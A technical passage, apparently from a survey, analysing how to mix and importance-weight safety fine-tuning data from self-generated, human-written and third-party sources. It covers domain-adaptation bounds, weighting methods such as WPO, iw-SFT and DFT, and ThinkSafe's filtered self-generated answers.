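The target consists of the prompts that users and attackers will send after release, paired with answers the developer would endorse. No sample of it exists when training starts. Logs from an earlier model can stand in for ordinary users' prompts, but attackers search for prompts that the finished model handles badly, so the target depends partly on the training itself. Ben-David and colleagues assume random samples from fixed distributions, and they bound the average error, which can be low even when an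 attack works. In the jailbreak tests by Fu and colleagues, at least one template worked for most of the harmful behaviours, but the model's error rate would be only 1.4% if the target gave every template the same probability.

The model's own output distribution is the wrong substitute for the target, even though a developer can sample from it freely and use perplexity to measure how far any dataset lies from it. A dataset that perfectly matched the output of the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B would contain compliant responses to nearly half of harmful prompts. Training on data close to the model's own output may disrupt the model less, but such data isn't necessarily close to approved behaviour.

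Another model can also serve as the target. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) sets fixed weights for the training domains to bring a base model close to a chosen target model, comparing the two by the log-likelihoods they assign to text. A developer could choose a model with a good safety record as the target and calculate everything the method needs, but the weights would then steer training towards the target's mistakes as well as its good behaviour.

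Even with the right prompts, someone has to supply the approved answers, and most prompts have many acceptable ones. If the developer measures loss against reference answers written by people, human-written training data will tend to look close to the target. Reference answers from the model itself would favour self-generated data in the same way. Having a judge rate the trained model's answers avoids this problem but introduces the judge's errors.

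A developer also needs the model to keep its abilities outside safety. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how much the choice of goal can affect the weights. The original weights for Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection, put 57.77% on mathematics and 4.65% on safety. Weights chosen to lower the combined loss across all domains for Llama-3.1-70B put 12.81% on mathematics and 25.25% on safety.

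Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that one mixture may not serve two targets well, even if a single predictor is best for both. In their construction, pooling a small dataset with a large one works well for the large one's distribution. On the small one's distribution, it gives an expected error at least 25 percentage points above that of the best predictor in the class, although training on the small dataset alone would have worked. Label noise can cause this without any systematic bias. Suppose a developer pools 100 correct labels with 80,000 nearly random ones. Chance will often leave a surplus of a few hundred wrong labels among the 80,000, enough to outweigh the 100 correct ones.

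### Same prompts, different answers

Safety datasets often share their prompts and differ only in the answers, which makes the distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ between them zero. If the target has the same prompts too, the bias in Theorem 4 of Ben-David and colleagues reduces to $2\sum_j\alpha_j\lambda_j$, where only $\lambda_j$ distinguishes the sources.

On shared prompts, $\lambda_j$ is at least the fraction of prompts where the source's answer differs from the approved one, because any predictor must disagree with at least one of the two answers. It equals that fraction if some predictor in the class always gives the approved answer. A source that complies with 20% of the requests it should refuse, and is otherwise correct, has $\lambda_j = 0.2$. Estimating $\lambda_j$ requires approved answers, which are labelled target data, so unlabelled prompts are not enough, however many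 there are.

Applying the bounds also requires deciding when two answers count as the same. Suppose the label records only whether an answer refuses. On a harmful prompt, a curt refusal, a person's careful explanation and the model's own refusal then all match the target, so $\lambda_j$ is zero for each and the bound does not distinguish between them. Yet the form of safe answers can matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues found that blunt refusals reduced reasoning accuracy far more than SafeChain examples did. If the label is instead the exact text, almost no two answers match and $\lambda_j$ is close to 1 for every source. A usable label would lie in between, perhaps a rubric for policy and helpfulness, and the weights would depend on the rubric.

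### From classifiers to language models

The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues concern yes-or-no predictions from a class of limited complexity, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the probabilities of whole sequences in a network with billions of parameters. If the bounds were applied literally, with a VC dimension of one billion and 10,000 examples, the rough sampling factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ would be about 316. Since no source's gap can exceed 3, the sampling term would be much larger than the bias term, and the best weights would lie within about 1% of each source's share of the data. Using the formula would then be almost the same as pooling all the data, however bad one source was.

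That surely overstates the sampling error. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually changes it only a little, so the effective complexity is probably far smaller. But there is no agreed figure to use instead.

The change of loss function is less of an obstacle. The general discrepancy already covers other losses, and Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, prove guarantees for cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that SFT minimises. They start with one trained predictor $h_k$ for each source, whose loss on its own source is at most $\epsilon$, and combine the predictors. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the rule is

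$$h_z(x,y)=\sum_{k}\frac{z_k D_k(x,y)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x,y)}\,h_k(x,y),$$

where $D_k(x,y)$ is the probability of the prompt and answer under source $k$, and the $z_k$ are weights that sum to 1. Each predictor counts most on the examples that its source was most likely to produce. Averaging the predictors in fixed proportions can fail even in very simple problems. With a suitable $z$, by contrast, the loss of $h_z$ is at most barely above $\epsilon$ on every mixture of the sources, so nobody has to know the target mixture in advance.

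The combined values $h_z(x,y)$ may not sum to 1 over the possible answers, as cross-entropy requires. Hoffman and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a rescaled version, provided that all sources answer a given prompt with the same probabilities. Safety sources plainly do not. For sources that answer differently, they let the weights depend on the prompt alone, and the guarantee weakens. One form of it replaces $\epsilon$ with

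$$\epsilon_T=\max_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sum_y\frac{D_T(y\mid x)^2}{D_k(y\mid x)}\right]\epsilon M},$$

where $D_T$ is the target and $M$ is the largest loss any predictor can incur. The sum equals 1 if source and target answer alike. If the target refuses 99% of the time and a source refuses 50% of the time, it is about 1.96. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=10$, the guaranteed loss then rises from 0.01 to 0.44. If a source never gives an answer that the target does give, the sum is infinite. The maximum runs over all sources, so one bad source is enough to ruin this guarantee.

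A cap of 10 nats is also unrealistic for long answers. At the perplexity of 7.35 that Lee and colleagues measured on STAR-1, a 100-token answer has a total loss of about 200 nats. The method needs a separate model for each source and an estimate of how likely each source was to produce a given prompt. It mixes those models' predictions at inference time, so its $z_k$ are not training weights.

### Three sources with assumed numbers

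Suppose, despite all this, that a developer wants to use the form of Theorem 4. There are 2,000 self-generated, 1,000 human-written and 7,000 third-party examples, so the shares $\beta_j$ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The gaps $A_j$, which combine half the distance between prompts with $\lambda_j$, are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30. These gaps are assumed numbers, as is the factor of 0.2 in the quantity to minimise:

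$$0.2\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_j}}+\sum_j\alpha_jA_j.$$

In Ben-David and colleagues' rough approximation, a sampling factor of 0.2 corresponds to a VC dimension of 400. The best weights are about 0.36 for self-generated data, 0.21 for human-written data and 0.44 for third-party data. One human-written example counts about 3.3 times as much as one third-party example. The effective sample size is about 7,500.

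Other values for the third-party gap and the sampling factor give very different weights:

| Sampling factor | Third-party gap | Self-generated weight | Human-written weight | Third-party weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 316 | any | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

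Raising the third-party gap from 0.30 to 0.45 cuts the weight on the third-party data, the largest source, from 44% to zero and reduces the effective sample size to about 3,000. Nobody has measured this gap for a real safety dataset, and two reasonable developers' estimates could easily differ by 0.15. The sampling factor is just as uncertain, and raising it to 1 while keeping the gap at 0.30 gives the third-party data nearly two thirds of the weight.

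### What if nobody knows which source is close?

A learner might hope to avoid the gaps altogether by letting the data show which sources are useful. Whether this can work is the subject of several papers by Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, begin with a single source and replace the additive distance with a transfer exponent $\rho$. It is the smallest number for which every predictor $h$ satisfies

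$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)\le C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_S$ and $\mathcal{E}_T$ are excess errors on source and target and $C$ is a constant. If $\rho=1$, halving the bound on source error also halves the bound on target error. With a larger $\rho$, progress on the source carries over more slowly.

The exponent can give a much more optimistic bound than a discrepancy does. In one example, the task is to find a cut-off at 0.5 on a line, with source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target inputs from 0 to 1. The labelled discrepancy is 0.25, so a bound that adds it to the source error never guarantees an error below 25%. However, the target error is at most twice the source error, so it approaches zero as source data grows. Unlike a discrepancy, the exponent can change when source and target are swapped. It can fall below 1 if the source has more examples near the decision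 boundary than the target does. A carefully labelled set of borderline requests might be such a source for safety training.

If both distributions are equally noisy, $m_S$ source examples are equivalent to roughly $m_S^{1/\rho}$ target examples. For 10,000 source examples, this is 10,000 at $\rho=1$, about 460 at $\rho=1.5$ and 100 at $\rho=2$. Adding this number to the $m_T$ real target examples gives a total at most twice the larger of the two. So a learner who knew which dataset was more informative could discard the other and still match the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Careful weighting can still matter, because a constant factor can amount to thousands of examples, but these rates are too coarse to settle the choice between a weight of 0.3 and one of 0.5.

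Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a procedure that comes close to this rate without knowing $\rho$. It keeps every predictor whose error on the labelled target data is statistically hard to distinguish from the lowest, then picks the one among them with the lowest source error. A second procedure, for choosing what data to buy, draws ever larger batches from source and target, spending about the same on each, and stops once either dataset is good enough alone. The total cost is close to that of the cheaper option. This procedure requires unlabelled target inputs. It also requires one predictor to be best on both distributions, which rules out sources that follow a different refusal policy.

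Combining the datasets can sometimes do much better than choosing one. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) call this the strong transfer regime, which arises when several predictors fit the source equally well but some of them fail on the target. For example, if violent words appear in every harmful prompt in a safety dataset and in none of the harmless ones, the dataset fits both a model that recognises harmful intent and one that refuses any prompt containing a violent word. A few harmless target prompts about killing a computer process would eliminate the second model, and the large source could then refine the first. This gain in rates is impossible when the loss and the class of predictors are both convex, as in linear regression. The paper also proves that simple pooling can miss the best rate, and so can using held-out target data to choose between a source-trained and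 a target-trained predictor. Its own procedure is nearly optimal in every regime but largely theoretical so far.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's no-free-lunch theorem covers a large number of sources with a few examples each, all sharing the same best predictor. The uninformative sources outnumber the informative ones and can look just like them. In the worst case, a learner that can't tell them apart can do no better than it could with the target data alone. If the learner also has a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target, the error can be as small as desired, given enough sources.

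Ranking the sources from nearest to farthest is far easier than estimating their distances. The learner forms pools from the nearest source, the nearest two, the nearest three and so on, then finds one predictor that does well on all of them. Mistakes in the ranking matter little unless they move a source across the cut-off between useful and harmful. If the labels are very clean, the ranking is unnecessary because pooling all the sources is close to optimal.

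The original theorem left open whether more data from each source would help. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that the impossibility holds no matter how many examples each source has. In their hard case, no method can do much better than pooling without outside information. They conclude that scientists need such information, such as which datasets are less contaminated.

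Neither theorem rules out finding good weights for three large datasets. The proof by Hanneke and Xu applies only when there are at least $n^{n\nu/(1-\nu)}$ sources with $n$ examples each, where $\nu$ runs from 0 for very noisy labels to 1 for clean ones. At $\nu=0.5$, ten examples per source already require ten billion sources. At the same noise level, the older proof covers only one or two examples per source. With one example, it needs about six million uninformative sources to hide a single good one. The results are more relevant to methods that weight every example separately, since each example then acts as its own source.

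### Ranking mixtures with a small trusted set

A bound that is far too loose to predict error could still help a developer choose the best mixture, as long as it ranks mixtures correctly. The review experiment supports this, since the weight that minimised the bound gave low test error. But Ben-David and colleagues advise choosing weights this way only with a reasonable measure of complexity and a small $\lambda$. Safety data lack such a measure, and $\lambda$ may account for the whole difference between their sources.

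A plausible error in one gap can make the calculated weights worse than equal weights. In the three-source example, the best weights bring the bound to 0.408, and weighting every example equally gives 0.435. If the third-party gap is 0.30 but the developer believes it is 0.45 and drops that source, the bound rises to 0.448.

A small trusted set of realistic prompts with carefully checked answers provides some of the missing information. If a source shares its prompts, a few hundred expert judgements are enough to estimate how often that source departs from the approved policy. For a departure rate near 10%, about 400 judgements give a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points. The developer can also use the trusted set to choose among candidate mixtures without estimating the gaps, as Mansour and colleagues do. The error this adds does not grow with the size of the model.

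Small differences in safety still take a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing attack success rates of 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 harmful prompts per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if the two tests use separate prompts. Mansour and colleagues' guarantee also includes the distance from the target to the best available mixture, which no search over mixtures can reduce. If none of the sources covers a certain kind of jailbreak, reweighting them will not add it, and a trusted set that also lacks it will not reveal the gap.

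## Can importance weighting correct for data from the wrong source?

The bounds for several sources limit the harm that a mismatched source can do. Importance weighting is more ambitious, since it tries to remove the mismatch by giving every example its own multiplier. An example's importance weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source. Write $P$ for the target, $Q$ for the source, $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $w(x,y)=P(x,y)/Q(x,y)$. The expected weighted loss on source data is then

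$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[w\,\ell]=\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell].$$

The source probabilities cancel, so the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. Suppose a source refuses half of all harmful requests and the target refuses 99% of them. Each refusal gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each compliant answer gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Among 1,000 source answers, the 500 refusals have a total weight of 990 and the 500 compliant answers have a total weight of 10, which matches the target's 99% refusal rate.

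The cancellation works only if the source can produce every answer that the target can. Suppose the target sometimes declines a request about self-harm and adds a helpline number, and the source never does. Neither weighting nor more data from the same source can supply such answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so model-written data formally meet the condition. This helps little in practice if the missing kind of answer would take a trillion samples to appear. A safety filter can also break the condition, because any answer it always rejects has a probability of exactly zero in the remaining data.

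### How unequal weights use up data

An importance-weighted estimate can be right on average and still be useless. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show this on a two-dimensional classification task where source and target are both Gaussian mixtures. Learning succeeded quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but when it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

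A narrow source rarely produces the outlying points that are common in the target, and those it does produce get very large weights. If both distributions are centred on zero, and the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target 10, the largest weight in a sample of $m$ points grows roughly as $m^{0.99}$. A few extreme points then determine which predictor the learner picks. The weights can also be too small. If the two distributions are equally wide but far apart, every weight in the sample will probably be close to zero, so the estimated probabilities of an event and of its opposite will both be close to zero.

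Cortes and colleagues measure the problem by the second moment of the weights, which is their average square:

$$d_2(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]=\sum_{z}\frac{P(z)^2}{Q(z)},$$

where $z$ is one example, here a prompt with its answer. The base-2 logarithm of $d_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. If source and target are identical, every weight is 1 and so is $d_2$. Otherwise the variance of the weights is $d_2-1$. In the Gaussian task, $d_2$ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's, which explains why 0.75 worked and 0.3 did not.

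For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors, losses between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than $M$, their bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor $h$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\left(\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2(P\,\|\,Q)\left(\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{m}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the target loss and $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted loss on $m$ source examples. With plenty of data, the square root is the larger of the two added terms, and it depends on the data only through $m/d_2$, the effective sample size. In the refusal example, $d_2$ is about 1.96, so 10,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 5,100 examples from the target.

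Weights often have no upper limit, and for that case Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound, which needs only a finite $d_2$:

$$R(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+2^{5/4}\sqrt{d_2(P\,\|\,Q)}\left(\frac{p\log\frac{2me}{p}+\log\frac4\delta}{m}\right)^{3/8}.$$

The number $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued losses. The error term shrinks a little more slowly, roughly as $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. There is also a lower limit on the error for bounded weights. If the class contains a predictor that is always wrong and the weights vary enough, then with at least a small fixed probability the weighted estimate for some predictor is off by $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4m}$ or more. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on $d_2$.

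### Small differences over long answers

The weight of a language model's answer is a product of one ratio per token. If the ratios are independent, their second moments multiply as well. Suppose each token's weight has a second moment of 1.02. This happens, for example, when the source chooses evenly between two tokens and the target picks one of them 57% of the time. For an answer of 500 tokens,

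$$d_2=1.02^{500}\approx 20{,}000,$$

so 10,000 examples carry the information of about half an example. The typical answer in this case has a weight of about 0.006, and rare answers with weights in the hundreds or thousands bring the average up to 1. A developer who calculated the effective sample size from the weights in hand would probably get a more reassuring figure, since a sample of 10,000 is likely to miss the very largest weights.

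The result is very sensitive to the size of the difference. Suppose one source makes a choice 51.6% of the time and the other 50%, which corresponds to a second moment of 1.001 per token. The second moment for the whole answer is then only 1.65, and the 10,000 examples are worth about 6,000.

Real tokens are not independent, but even without that assumption, the second moment $d_2$ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)}$. If the KL divergence averages 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token answer, it totals 10 nats, and $d_2$ is at least 22,000.

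Much of this loss could come from differences unrelated to safety. Two writers who follow the same policy but prefer different words will differ throughout a response. If source and target differed only in the first ten tokens, where the safety instruction of Fu and colleagues had the most effect, a second moment of 1.02 per token would make $d_2$ about 1.22, and the 10,000 examples would be worth about 8,200.

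### What the usual repairs cost

Developers can reduce the variance of the weights, but each method brings back some bias. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit, so it gives too little weight to answers that the source produces too rarely. Suppose the source refuses 1% of harmful requests and the target refuses 99%. A refusal then has a weight of 99 and a compliant answer a weight of about 0.01. With a limit of 10, refusals make up 91% of the total weight, and a model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would comply with 9% of the requests instead of the target's 1%. In the experiments of Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They sped up learning by sorting the weights into quantiles and giving every example the average weight of its quantile.

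Normalising divides every weight by the sum of all the weights. This fixes weights that are all close to zero, and the bias it introduces shrinks as the dataset grows, provided that $d_2$ is finite. It does not help when one example's weight is far larger than the rest, because that example still gets nearly all the weight.

Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Ackermann and colleagues used it on a reward model, the model that scores answers in reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the language model wrote, and its scores become less accurate as the language model changes. They therefore retrained it with importance weights that favour the answers the current model would give. For a pair of answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, the exact weight is

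$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the answers. In the language experiments they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 20,000 into 1.01. On a summarisation task, their method beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for standard reinforcement learning. But a version that used no weights and only updated the reference model in the KL penalty reached 67.5%. In these single runs, the weights account for at most about a third of the improvement.

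The most common fix for language models is to weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the ratios of the tokens before it. This keeps the second moment at 1.02 instead of 20,000, but it can give harmful text in safety data far too much weight. Suppose the source complies with half of the harmful requests and the target with 1%, and that both continue in the same way once they start to comply. Every token of a compliant answer should then have a weight of 0.02. Token-level weighting gives 0.02 to the opening, where the two distributions differ, and 1 to the hundreds of tokens of harmful instructions that follow.

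### Which probabilities does a developer have?

An exact weight requires the source and target probabilities, and Cortes and colleagues assume that the learner knows the ratio of the two. For self-generated data, a developer can compute the source probability with the frozen copy of the model that wrote the answers. The calculation must account for the sampling temperature, any instruction added to the prompt, and the filter, which makes each surviving answer more probable.

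A developer can do the same calculation for a third-party model with public parameters, if they know which model wrote the data. That isn't always clear, and papers disagree about which model wrote SafeChain. Companies that sell access to a closed model may return no token probabilities, or only those of the most likely tokens. Human-written data has no token probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate them by fitting a language model to the text. Small errors in those estimates multiply over a long answer, just as real differences do.

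The target probability is even harder to estimate, because nobody can calculate how likely an ideally safe model would be to produce a particular text. A developer with a model that gave this probability could sample training answers from it and wouldn't need to reweight data from other sources.

Weights for broad categories of prompt are much more practical. If role-play jailbreaks make up 5% of a dataset and 20% of the harmful requests in use, each one gets a weight of 4 and every other prompt a weight of 0.84. The mean squared weight is about 1.47, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 6,800. This corrects the mix of requests the model trains on, but not how the source answers them.

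### Do large networks ignore weights?

A few years before the language-model methods appeared, Byrd and Lipton (2018) questioned in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* whether large neural networks respond to importance weights at all. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, networks with very different weights labelled similar shares of the test images as dogs. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. Removing examples of one class, however, did change the final predictions.

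Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the cause is the loss function, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls roughly as $e^{-z}$ once an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a margin $z$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(z-\ln w)}$, which is the same as subtracting the constant $\ln w$ from the margin. As training increases the margins without limit, this constant becomes negligible. With a loss that falls as $1/z$, the weight rescales the margin instead, so its effect lasts. In image experiments with unbalanced training data, weighted losses of this kind gave up to nine percentage points higher accuracy than weighted cross-entropy.

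The dispute matters less for safety fine-tuning than it might seem, because the effect of the weights takes a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually train BERT for three or four passes over the data, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights also keep their effect when the same prompt appears with conflicting answers, because no model can fit both perfectly. If a refusal has a weight of 3 and a compliant answer to the same prompt has a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the model refuses 75% of the time.

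### What the language-model methods do

Several methods for fine-tuning language models borrow the idea of importance weighting but leave out the safe target. Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, introduced, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight for each of its two answers:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

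where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is one divided by the answer's perplexity. At the perplexities that Lee and colleagues measured for Qwen3-1.7B, a self-generated safety answer would get a weight of about 0.65 and a STAR-1 answer about 0.14. If both answers in a pair came from the same source, a self-generated pair would count about 22 times as much as a STAR-1 pair. The default version of WPO also divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the model, so that the model's own answers get weights near 1.

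Using WPO instead of plain DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct. The test measured general instruction-following, and Zhou and colleagues note that their training data do not cover safety. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weight is not a true importance weight, because it omits the probability of the answer under the model that wrote it. The weight would be correct only if that model had been equally likely to write every possible answer. WPO still did better than DPO in most of their summarisation tests, though not in their chatbot tests.

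Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) starts from reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered answers maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Let the reward be 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, and let $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that produced the answers. The expected reward is the average of $u$ times the reward over those answers, and for any positive $v$

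$$u\ge v\left(1+\ln\frac{u}{v}\right),$$

with equality when $v=u$. Setting $v=1$ gives ordinary SFT. The bound becomes tighter if $v$ follows the current value of $u$, and training then multiplies each log-probability by that ratio. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), iw-SFT applies the ratio to each token and clips it to between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

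If training starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio is initially 1 everywhere, so iw-SFT begins as ordinary SFT. Later it gives more weight to tokens whose probability has risen and less to those whose probability has fallen. The derivation requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be the true source of the data. If people wrote the answers and the developer uses a frozen copy of the initial model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio only measures how training has changed the model and doesn't correct for the data's source.

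Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the current model's probability of that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, justify this by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the answers itself. The rewritten gradient contains a reward of 1 for matching the training answer exactly and a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$, which they blame for unstable training and poor generalisation. The algebra is correct, but SFT never samples from the model, so it avoids the sampling noise that such a weight would cause. The gradient with respect to a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is also bounded. For a training token of probability $p$, its size is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT, so at $p=0.01$ the DFT gradient is one hundredth the size of the SFT gradient.

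DFT can still work very well. Training on 100,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6% with DFT, but only to 18.0% with SFT. *GFT* (2026) derives the same hidden weight and replaces pure imitation with a method that adjusts this weight and compares groups of answers.

A comparison in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a safety benchmark. It trained three instruction-tuned models on mathematics with each method and measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests as well as safety, with higher scores better on both:

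| Model | Measure | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 59.4 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 36.5 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 73.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Safety | 65.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |

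DFT kept every model's safety score within about one point of its starting value or slightly above it, but Llama gained only a quarter as much in mathematics from DFT as from SFT. Both results are probably because DFT changes the model less. iw-SFT did not consistently score higher than SFT on safety. Since the training data contained only mathematics, the comparison measures how well each method preserves existing safety, not how well it teaches new safe behaviour.

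### Closer to the model or closer to safety?

WPO, iw-SFT and DFT all weight the data towards the current model, which can mean weighting it away from safe behaviour. In the earlier example, where the source refuses half of all harmful requests, weighting towards safe behaviour gave refusals a weight of 1.98 and compliant answers 0.02. If the current model complies with 90% of those requests, weighting towards it gives refusals a weight of 0.2 and compliant answers 1.8.

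Filtering out harmful answers removes only part of this problem. Suppose the data contain one good refusal for each of two prompts, and the model would give that refusal 90% of the time on one prompt and 1% on the other. Weighting by the answer's probability makes the prompt the model already handles well count 90 times as much as the one where it needs training. Averaging over tokens, as WPO does, reduces the effect. DFT's training signal can still be very weak at the start of a refusal, where the first token may have a low probability.

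Preference pairs are a partial exception, because the labels still show which answer is better and the weight only sets how much each pair counts. A high weight seems sensible when the model is likely to give the rejected answer, since that is a mistake it actually makes. Zhou and colleagues found that weighting by the rejected answer alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen answer alone was worse than plain DPO in most settings.

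A developer who wants safe answers that are also close to the model can make both part of the target. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if it is not, and let $Z(x)$ be the probability that the current model answers prompt $x$ safely. The target

$$P_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

has a smaller KL divergence to the model than any other distribution that contains only safe answers, namely $-\ln Z(x)$ nats. Dividing by $Z(x)$ also restores the weight of difficult prompts. If the model has only one safe answer to a prompt and gives it 1% of the time, that answer has a probability of 1 under the target.

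Reweighting other people's answers to match this target would still require their source probabilities and would still lose most of the data when answers are long. Filtered answers from the current model match the target without weights, as long as the developer keeps the same number for every prompt. Each safe answer takes about $1/Z(x)$ samples, or 100 on a prompt where 1% of the model's answers are safe. Any errors in the safety judge become part of the target.

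## Do a model's own safe answers make better supervised training data?

In theory, a developer who wants safe answers close to what the model would already write should sample the model's own answers and discard the unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues built ThinkSafe on this idea for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason this way often makes it less safe.

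### How ThinkSafe makes its data

ThinkSafe uses the prompts from SafeChain, about 40,000 harmful and harmless requests, but not its answers. The frozen copy answers the harmful prompts with the added refusal instruction and the harmless ones without it, so that these answers preserve its usual helpfulness. Llama-Guard filters both sets, and the model then goes through three passes of ordinary SFT on the original prompts and the remaining answers. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

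The instruction does far more than the filter to make the answers safe. With the instruction, Llama-Guard rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts. The highest rejection rate was 12.86%, for the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model (a family of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output). Switching the filter to WildGuard hardly changed the results, but the wording of the instruction mattered more. On Qwen3-0.6B, asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to more harmful answers than just telling it to refuse.

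### Why filtered answers lie closest to the model

Lemma 4.1 of Lee and colleagues proves that no safe target is closer to the starting model than the filtered distribution $P_{\text{safe}}$. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the frozen copy and $Z$ as the probability that its answer to a given prompt passes the filter, any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\ln Z+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,P_{\text{safe}}).$$

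The proof takes one substitution. Every accepted answer satisfies $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=Z\,P_{\text{safe}}(y)$, so

$$\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{r(y)}{Z\,P_{\text{safe}}(y)}=-\ln Z+\sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{r(y)}{P_{\text{safe}}(y)},$$

where the last step uses the fact that $r$ sums to 1. The final sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $r=P_{\text{safe}}$.

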